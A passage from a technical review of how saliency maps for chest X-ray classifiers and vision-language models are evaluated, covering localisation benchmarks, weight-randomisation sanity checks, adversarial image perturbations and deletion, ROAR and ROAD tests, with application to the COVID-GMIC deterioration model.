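The journal article, published later in 2022, revised some of the preprint's figures, including the 26.6% and the 0.357, so they are best read as approximate, but the overall gap is not in doubt. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) takes average hit rates from the benchmark of 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for radiologists, over the nine findings other than support devices.

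Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the human benchmark on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation, where its IoU was 56.1% higher. The maps may still not have found consolidation better than experts did. Radiologists use some discretion in drawing the edge of a finding, and even their best average IoU, for an enlarged heart, was 0.720. Qiu later measured the outlines and found that the benchmark group's typically had only 68% of the area of the reference outlines. An outline that size can't have an IoU above 0.68 even if it lies entirely inside the reference, whereas a broad heatmap can score higher when the reference outline is large. Grad-CAM's hit rate, which doesn't depend on the size of the outline drawn, was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

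Overlap was better when the network gave a finding a higher probability, but the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285. The ensemble's maps had a higher IoU than a single network's for all ten findings. COVID-GMIC always takes its patches from a single network's maps, so the benchmark's scores may somewhat overstate what such a design can do.

### How much comes from the usual position of disease

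The heart is in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the middle of the image would score well for an enlarged heart without using anything about the patient. To find out how much of a localisation score arises this way, Qiu compared the box drawn from each map with three control boxes of the same size. One was shifted from the original position, one was placed at random, and one was placed at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map had to score higher than the best control.

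In the table, a box is correct if at least a tenth of its area lies inside the radiologist's box, and results are averaged over findings. The networks for ChestX-ray14 (the NIH collection) and CheXlocalize were both DenseNet-121 models.

| Images | Method | Map's own box | Best moved box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Class activation map | 0.490 | 0.392 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.406 |
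| CheXlocalize | Class activation map | 0.653 | 0.606 |
| CheXlocalize | Grad-CAM | 0.598 | 0.606 |

Boxes keep most of their score when moved to a place unrelated to the saliency map. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's boxes did slightly worse than their displaced copies. For an enlarged heart in ChestX-ray14, a control based on class activation maps was right every time. By this measure, both methods reliably beat the controls on only two of eight individual findings in CheXlocalize.

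The task is possible, because radiologists beat the same kind of control on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group served as the reference. Their test was somewhat easier, since it used only findings that both groups had marked. The controls are also strict, because each map must outscore the best of three. Even so, a localisation score needs a comparison of this kind to count as evidence that a map responds to the individual patient.

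### Newer models

CheXlocalize tested convolutional networks, and newer designs have not consistently matched radiologists either. For example, Chapagai and colleagues report hit rates of 0.575 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

EVA-X is a foundation model for chest X-rays, trained on about 520,000 images without disease labels to learn general features that developers can adapt to specific tasks. When Qiu applied Grad-CAM to a classifier built on EVA-X, the map was completely flat for 406 of 984 marked findings. The class activation map still worked, so the failure came from Grad-CAM rather than from a lack of spatial information in the model.

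General-purpose multimodal models can also state a location in words. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 by 8 grid over each CheXlocalize image, told the model which finding was present and asked which cell showed it best. A cell normally counted as a hit if at least half of it lay inside the reference outline. The hit rates for radiologists and Grad-CAM are based on points rather than cells, so they are only roughly comparable with the model's.

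| Source of the location | Average hit rate over nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the score of MedGemma, a medical model, to 32.0%. GPT-5's misses were mostly near the finding or in a plausible part of the chest, and 6.3% of its answers were anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on an enlarged heart, scoring 89.1% to GPT-5's 72.0%. GPT-4 chose central cells almost every time, while GPT-5's choices varied more, as the true locations do. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

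The cell that a model names is also a different kind of evidence from a saliency map, because the model could name the correct cell without having used that part of the image for its diagnosis. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied the internal attention of such models by comparing attention and saliency maps with the CheXlocalize outlines. No vision-language model had more than 22% of its map's total value inside the outline. The paper contrasts this with two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, whose maps scored clearly better than shuffled ones. But on two measures, a fine-tuned MedGemma localised at least as well as the DenseNet-121 classifier. Its raw attention had 21.4% of its total value inside the outline and a hit rate of 42.9%, compared with 20.9% and 37.5% for the classifier.

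Some report generators now add boxes to their text. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) describes MAIRA-2, which writes a sentence and then gives coordinates for the region that supports it. MAIRA-2 was trained on radiology sentences paired with boxes, which directly rewards agreement with human marks. A high IoU therefore shows that it has learned where annotators put boxes, but the box could be right even if the sentence came mainly from phrases common in reports. *CURE* (2026) trains a similar generator and scores the boxes by IoU and the text separately, but neither score measures whether the sentence depends on the region in the box. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) measures IoU for anatomical structures, but a model that can find the right lung can't necessarily find a lesion in it.

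### Why localisation and faithfulness can come apart

A localisation score depends on both the model and the saliency method. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor score could come from a model that uses the wrong part of the image, a method that misrepresents a good model, or both. The possibilities are:

| | The map shows what the model uses | The map shows something else |
|---|---|---|
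| The model uses the marked disease | Good localisation | Poor, or good by coincidence |
| The model uses something else | Poor localisation | Poor, or good by coincidence |

A map that localises poorly may therefore still be faithful, as in the metal token example, and the model may still be sound. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so a network might reasonably use an enlarged heart as evidence of fluid. A faithful map would then highlight the heart, but a benchmark with outlines of the fluid would count this as an error.

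Good localisation does not prove faithfulness either, because a map made without using the classifier can localise disease about as well as maps computed from it. Qiu built such a map by comparing the features of each patch of an X-ray with those at the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and highlighting unusual patches. On ChestX-ray14, its boxes reached an IoU of 0.1 for 50.4% of findings on average, compared with 48.4% for the class activation map and 53.3% for Grad-CAM.

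Multiplying this map by the class activation map raised the figure to 59.8%. Qiu then compared each map with how much the classifier's score changed when parts of the image were occluded. The rank correlation was 0.223 for the class activation map alone and 0.154 for the product. Both are low, but the product matched the classifier's score changes less well even though it matched the radiologists' marks better. The order was the same for three architectures and on CheXlocalize. Qiu therefore recommends the product for finding disease and the class activation map for explaining a prediction.

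Sadanandan and Behzadan found a similar divergence within one model family. Full fine-tuning raised the hit rate of MedGemma's attention on CheXlocalize from 7.2% to 42.9%. On PadChest, another set of X-rays, the correlation between attention and the effect of covering each patch went from −0.098 before fine-tuning to −0.168 after. On a third set the correlations were around 0.06, so the sign varied between datasets. Better localisation did not come with a map that better reflected which regions affected the answer in either case.

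The extreme case is a model that doesn't use the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that receives both the X-ray and the question, answered "yes" whenever it gave an answer, and it kept all its correct answers when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat. In 452 of the questions, the finding was present and a radiologist had marked it, so "yes" was correct. A heatmap over the marked region would look convincing and have an excellent localisation score, but the model would have given the same answer without that region.

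Localisation can help assess faithfulness if researchers first show that the model depends on the marked region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly and used an image editor to remove the finding from the marked region. They kept a case only if this edit reversed the answer and editing the rest of the image did not. In the cases they kept, a map that misses the region misses something the answer depends on. The test requires realistic edits, because an artefact inside the region could also reverse the answer.

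Xiong and colleagues applied 11 existing methods to six vision-language models and found that none was reliable. With direct yes-or-no answers, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 34%, 9% and 20% on the three datasets. One attention method beat it on the first dataset with 39%, but only by highlighting nearly the whole image, including 99.9% of the marked area. The marks in that dataset are large, so a map that highlights everything gets a fairly high IoU. The researchers' own method, MedFocus, hides one anatomical region at a time and reports the region whose hiding most lowers the probability of the original answer. It reached 54%, 15% and 33%.

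### A forecast has no location to mark

For COVID-GMIC, there are no radiologists' outlines to compare the highlighted regions with. Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia out of their benchmark because it is a clinical diagnosis, which a radiologist can't make from the image alone. Deterioration, which COVID-GMIC predicts, is even further from anything visible, since an admission to intensive care has no location in the chest that a radiologist could outline.

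Radiologists could outline the opacities already present. Agreement with those outlines would show that the maps highlight current disease, but a model that recognised pneumonia and couldn't predict deterioration could score just as well. If a model also used an enlarged heart as a sign of frailty, its score would fall, although the heart might well be relevant. The outlines would be least helpful for patients like the 74-year-old man who deteriorated early despite his milder lung findings. They would also be the same for all four time windows, so they couldn't show whether the 24-hour and 96-hour maps should differ.

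Radiologists could mark new opacities on later X-rays, but those marks might not be a better reference. A model could use signs in the right lung to correctly predict that disease will spread to the left. Patients who deteriorate because of a stroke or a clot outside the lungs might have no new opacity to mark.

IoU would also be a poor measure for the patches. A 256-pixel patch covers one sixteenth of the X-ray, while the median reference outline in CheXlocalize covers 19.4% of the image. Even a patch entirely inside such an outline would have an IoU of only 0.32. Six non-overlapping patches that together contained the whole outline would have an IoU of 0.52, because they cover nearly twice its area. It would be fairer to measure how much of the outlined disease the patches contain, again compared with random patches inside the lungs. Tests that alter the network or the X-ray don't require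 an outline, so they can be applied to forecasts as well as diagnoses.

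## Do the maps change when the model changes?

One such test keeps the image the same and changes the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that barely changes when they are replaced can't show what the network learned. The researchers compare such a map to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, but its output can look much like a saliency map and can outline the object that a network has recognised.

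### The randomisation test

In the main version of the test, the researchers randomised the network's last layer and made a new map, then randomised the layer before it as well and made another, continuing towards the input until no trained weights remained. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while keeping the rest. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a normal network. For example, if a map looked the same when the network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

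Adebayo and colleagues randomised layers in a network trained on photographs and in smaller ones trained on images of digits and clothing. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every rectifier on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

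The result was less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the image, such as integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Multiplication carries the image's own structure into the map. Here are three pixels of an imaginary X-ray:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained network | Product | Gradient, random network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
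| Air outside the body | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Soft tissue | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Bone | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.9 |

If the display shows only the size of each product, bone ranks first, soft tissue second and air last in both networks' maps, so the rank correlation between the maps is 1. With the signs included, it is −1. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference in real maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

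The choice of similarity measure also affected the results for Grad-CAM. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps of the photograph network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

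Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. The figures below come from this preprint. A journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, followed in November 2021. The researchers used two public datasets, one of 10,675 X-rays with outlines of pneumothorax and one of 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. They tested eight methods: the five above, SmoothGrad, a smoothed form of integrated gradients, and XRAI. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by integrated gradients.

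They set four criteria:

- Localisation: the map should match the marked disease better than the average of all marks in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient.
- Sensitivity to weights: the map should change when the weights become random.
- Repeatability: two networks with the same architecture, trained separately, should produce similar maps.
- Reproducibility: networks with different architectures, here Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, should produce similar maps.

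For repeatability and reproducibility, a method needed an average SSIM above 0.5. The table gives the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

| Method | Localisation | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
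| Integrated gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail | Fail / fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / pass |
| XRAI | Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |

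No saliency method passed every test. Arun and colleagues measured localisation with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a map covers the marked pixels and few others. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224, the average mark scored 0.142, and smoothed integrated gradients came last with 0.024. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average mark 0.465, and smoothed integrated gradients 0.160. Networks that the researchers trained on the marks did better, scoring 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia.

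On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

To judge sensitivity to weights, the researchers needed to decide how much change is enough. They took 50 random pairs of X-rays, made maps for them with the trained network, and measured how similar the two maps in each pair were. A method passed if randomising every layer made its maps for the same X-ray less similar than that. These are the SSIM values:

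| Method | Pneumothorax: after randomisation | Pneumothorax: between X-rays | Pneumonia: after randomisation | Pneumonia: between X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
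| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Several pass or fail results depend on tiny differences. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and the plain gradient failed by 0.011, although the standard deviations were between about 0.05 and 0.11. The threshold is also more lenient for a method whose maps look alike for every patient. Guided Grad-CAM's maps for different X-rays were so similar that it passed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.409, while the plain gradient failed with 0.250.

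XRAI fails most clearly: on pneumothorax, its maps from a random network were more similar to the originals (SSIM 0.814) than its maps from a second trained network were (0.643). XRAI takes its regions from the image, which may explain much of its apparent consistency.

Guided backpropagation failed in the original study. Here it passed only after the researchers had randomised every layer, and its maps stayed above the threshold at all earlier stages.

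An earlier short paper by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used the pneumonia images but measured rank correlation and overlap with the boxes. By those measures, only the Grad-CAM maps changed much. Plain gradients and smoothed integrated gradients did not, although both passed the test on pneumonia with SSIM.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

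A map can change simply because it is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace the problem to one factor in SSIM. For corresponding patches of maps A and B, it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored both the model and the X-ray and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass.

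Binder and colleagues also checked the randomisation test's ranking against a second test, which keeps the network fixed and blurs the most highlighted parts of the image. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients in this test, though it had ranked below both in the randomisation test.

They also point out that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a uniform stretch of grass, no random layer on top can respond to it, so the map should stay dark there. Strong features also tend to stay important. Suppose one feature is five times as strong as another and both get random weights. When the stronger feature contributes positively, the weaker one contributes more only about 6% of the time.

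Skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores and the maps both stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Similar maps were the correct result, because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the original test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network that responds to edges will highlight the digit, and so should a trained one. To create images for which the two networks' maps should differ, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one, because its maps covered both photographs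 for random networks but only the espresso for the trained network.

The same problem could arise with an enlarged heart. The heart's border is a strong edge on any chest X-ray, so a saliency map might highlight it for a random network, and should also highlight it for a network that has correctly learned to judge the heart's size. We could then learn little about the saliency method from the similarity between the two maps.

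None of these critics defends maps that do not depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check but reject using its similarity scores to rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld think the condition it checks may be too weak to separate existing methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, the maps Chapagai and colleagues studied at three hospital sites passed the test but did not reveal which predictions were wrong.

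The opposite check is whether maps stay the same when the model barely changes. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small transformer for medical images, including chest X-rays. The model gives each of 196 image patches an evidence value, averages the values to get the class score, and rescales them to make a map. Angelakis converted the trained networks to lower-precision arithmetic, which changed about one prediction in 4,000. The old and new maps had an average cosine similarity above 0.999. The average overlap between their top 10% of patches, which is more informative, was 0.97.

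Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. Two unrelated maps with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. The overlap of the top patches is the more relevant measure for a model that cuts out the brightest parts of the map.

### When two good networks have different maps

Arun and colleagues assessed repeatability and reproducibility by comparing maps from different trained networks. Their two Inception v3 networks for pneumothorax had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907, and their DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.909. But SmoothGrad maps from the two Inception networks had an SSIM of only 0.176. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), networks that differed only in their random training seed also produced clearly different maps.

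The maps may disagree because the models use different features. One network might recognise heart failure mainly from an enlarged heart, and another mainly from fluid around the lungs. They could be equally accurate, and faithful maps of them would differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but they consider some consistency desirable. It would be convenient for a hospital, where a software update could otherwise move the highlights on every X-ray. But consistency doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a method that only copied the edges in the image would produce the same map for every model.

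The 0.5 cut-off is also hard to defend. On the pneumonia images, one network's Grad-CAM maps of different X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.542. Two networks could therefore pass even if their maps of the same X-ray were less alike than one network's maps of different X-rays are on average. For XRAI on pneumothorax, two networks' maps of the same X-ray were barely more similar (0.643) than one network's maps of different X-rays (0.631).

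The comparison with networks trained to outline disease is also uneven. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax, but both networks were trained on the same outlines. A pneumothorax also usually fills a small part of the image, so most of each output is empty, and SSIM counts matching empty areas as identical.

### Separating the map from the prediction

Researchers can also alter the X-ray instead of the network, with changes too slight for people to notice. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps*. Their extended study, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, covers seven saliency methods and two networks trained to detect five findings on Stanford X-rays. An optimisation program searched for pixel changes that would either reverse the prediction while keeping the map or change the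 map while keeping the prediction.

Both attacks worked on every method.

| Attack | AUC before | AUC after | Similarity to the original map (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the prediction, keep the map | 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Move the map, keep the prediction | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

In one example of the first attack, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the highlighted regions stayed much the same. In the second attack, the program moved the highlights towards a square in the top right corner of the image. The SSIM between the resulting maps and that target was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 to 0.94 for the other methods. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map was never above 0.26 in the first attack or 0.13 in the second.

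A simple calculation shows how the first attack is possible. A model could score an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels by multiplying each pixel value by a fixed weight, either 0.01 or −0.01, and adding the results. Changing every pixel by one hundredth of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 5, which is enough to lower a probability from 67% to just over 1%. The gradient map doesn't change, because it consists of the weights. It still correctly describes what the model is sensitive to, so this kind of failure doesn't prove that the map was wrong about the original image.

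The way Grad-CAM maps are displayed probably explains part of the result. In a DenseNet-121, the average of the cells in the full class activation map equals the class score minus the bias. When the probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, the score fell by about 4.6, so the average cell must have fallen by the same amount. The picture can look the same only because Grad-CAM discards negative cells or because the software rescales the rest, and a clinician who saw the raw values would have noticed the change.

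Changing the map while keeping the prediction is more troubling for clinical use, because a manipulated image could make a model seem to rely on a harmless region. But such changes don't arise by accident, and the program that found them used the network's internal details. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internals, using images they had altered with their own networks. The prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its maps for the original and altered images stayed above 0.88.

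Two physicians looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and tried to pick the altered image in each pair. The physician with 15 years of experience was right in 44.8% of pairs, and the one with two years in 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot, but 23.3% is too far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing to be luck. Unless the physicians could leave pairs unanswered, the less experienced one may have seen a difference and usually mistaken the altered image for the original.

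Changes in training may make saliency maps more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for slightly altered images, makes the maps sharper but can make them less stable in relation to the output. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored much of the lost stability.

### Applying the tests to COVID-GMIC

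In COVID-GMIC, randomising the layers from the output towards the input would at first have no effect on the maps, because the local network, the attention layer and the layer that produces the final prediction Fₜ all come after the maps. Randomising all three would make Fₜ worthless and change the attention scores, but the maps and patches would stay the same. The maps therefore can't show anything that those parts learned.

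Randomising the weights wₜₖ that turn features into maps, and then the global network's layers, would test the maps themselves. Randomising one layer might change little, because the global network is a ResNet-18 and has skip connections. It would help to record the global prediction Gₜ at each step, since a stable map is a problem only if the prediction has changed.

The selected patches need a separate test, because even a random network would yield six ordinary-looking squares, and some would overlap the original ones by chance. If the lungs fill ten of the 16 patch-sized squares, as in the earlier calculation, six non-overlapping random patches inside them would cover 60% of the original patches' area on average. An alternative baseline, following Arun and colleagues, is the overlap between the patches that the trained network chooses for different patients. Randomising the network should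 reduce overlap with the original patches to that level or lower.

Comparing against random weights is also a weak test for COVID-GMIC, which first learned to recognise 14 findings on ChestX-ray14. A stricter test, and a more useful one for a forecasting model, would take that earlier network and train it further on the COVID-19 X-rays with the deterioration labels shuffled between patients. If its patches fell in the same places as COVID-GMIC's, then COVID-GMIC's patches would probably reflect general signs of lung disease rather than anything it had learned about which patients deteriorate.

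The developers could measure repeatability without training more networks, since the reported risk is already an average over nine. If the nine networks yield different patches for the same patient, each set may still show what its own network uses, but the six patches a clinician sees would depend on which network the software displays.

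## What happens to the prediction when highlighted regions are removed?

If a prediction depends on a highlighted region, removing that region should change the prediction. Researchers test this by keeping the trained network fixed, covering parts of the image in the order given by the saliency map, and recording the output at each step. But the removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the result can depend on the replacement chosen.

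### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two measures that are now standard. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of the image from most to least highlighted.
2. Replace the first few percent with a constant value and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original image remains.
4. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

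Deletion removes the most highlighted parts of the image first. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most highlighted parts first, so a larger area is better. These areas are called deletion and insertion scores here to avoid confusion with the AUC.

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, and two maps rank the four quarters of the image differently:

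| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Each step is a strip 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For map A the heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the total area is 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.30. The quarter that mattered most to the prediction is removed first under map A and third under map B.

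The score depends only on how a map ranks the quarters, so two maps with the same ranking get the same score even if one is twenty times as bright. A good score therefore doesn't show that brightness is proportional to importance.

The two measures also give better scores to different maps. In the earlier example, where an opacity in either lung is enough for the model's prediction, the deletion curve stays high until both opacities are gone, while the insertion curve rises as soon as either comes back. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out small, sharp regions score better on deletion, and more spread-out maps score better on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from something like a black rectangle.

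For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, because on a plain canvas the network might classify a restored oval region as a balloon. For deletion, they filled the removed regions with a constant value, because a good network can often predict the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### A blacked-out patch is an unfamiliar image

Covering part of the lung with a black square produces an image unlike the complete X-rays the network was trained on. If the network's output changes, the cause could be the missing tissue or the square itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the distortion caused by the square "missingness bias".

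In one experiment, researchers blacked out small squares at random in everyday photographs. With half of each photograph covered, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was reacting to the pattern of squares. Its predictions already had little to do with the photograph when a quarter was covered.

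Jain and colleagues then ranked regions at random and with LIME maps for three networks: the one being tested, a copy trained from a different random start, and one with a different architecture. Covering the top-ranked regions changed the tested network's prediction at about the same rate under all four rankings. LIME also covers regions to make its maps, so the bias could have spoiled the maps, the test or both.

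In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan in which a network correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out other parts of the scan, the network changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

Filling a removed region with black is especially awkward on a chest X-ray because air also looks black. A black square over an opacity might pass for clear lung, which is roughly what the test requires, but a black square over the heart shows something anatomically impossible.

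### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train a new network on the altered images, so that the altered test images resemble its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They made a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the most highlighted pixels with the average colour, and trained the new network from scratch. If the highlighted pixels were the informative ones, the new network should be much less accurate.

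In a control experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on altered images, rather than because information was lost. Under ROAR, which retrains the network after removing the highest-ranked pixels, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than a random ranking.

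ROAR has a serious drawback for judging a particular medical model, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the original. If the original relied on the right lung and the map correctly highlighted it, the new network could learn to diagnose from the left lung, and accuracy would hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant pixels, and suggest removing pixels in stages so that accuracy drops sharply once all the redundant ones are gone.

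The position of the removed region can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, but when that region is removed, a retrained network can still infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues also trained a network on small photographs from ten classes, using only the masks, which show which pixels a method selected. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Jethani and colleagues found the same kind of leak in models that select their own inputs.

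### Filling the gap, or leaving it out

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed regions harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.5 and the diagonal ones 0.2, the pixel becomes 4/6 × 0.5 + 4/12 × 0.2 = 0.40. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the smooth filling.

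The new filling made the tests more consistent. A good saliency method should do well whether researchers remove the most or the least highlighted pixels first. The rank correlation between those two versions of the test was −0.01 with a constant filling and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filling. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, so ROAD skips the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

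ROAD works better for scattered pixels than for large patches. If it filled a 256-pixel square of lung using only the pixels around its border, the square would become a smooth grey area without ribs or blood vessels, which again looks unlike any real X-ray.

Both ROAR and ROAD also reward blurry maps. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, since the blur is the same whatever the network does. Yet Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. When they replaced half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained, accuracy was 71% with random scattered pixels removed and 28% with one random rectangle removed. Removing a set of patches could easily lower accuracy more than removing scattered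 pixels because of their shape alone, so a fair random comparison needs regions of the same shape.

A vision transformer offers a cleaner solution because it can leave patches out. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches, the transformer usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. With this method, its LIME maps also clearly outperformed random ones. Attention masking serves the same purpose by keeping the patches in place but preventing the rest of the network from using them.

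Neither works for an ordinary convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels, and COVID-GMIC consists mainly of two such networks. Sridhar and colleagues found that even a model's built-in support for missing inputs could increase the bias, although their clearest cases were decision-tree models for tables of clinical data.

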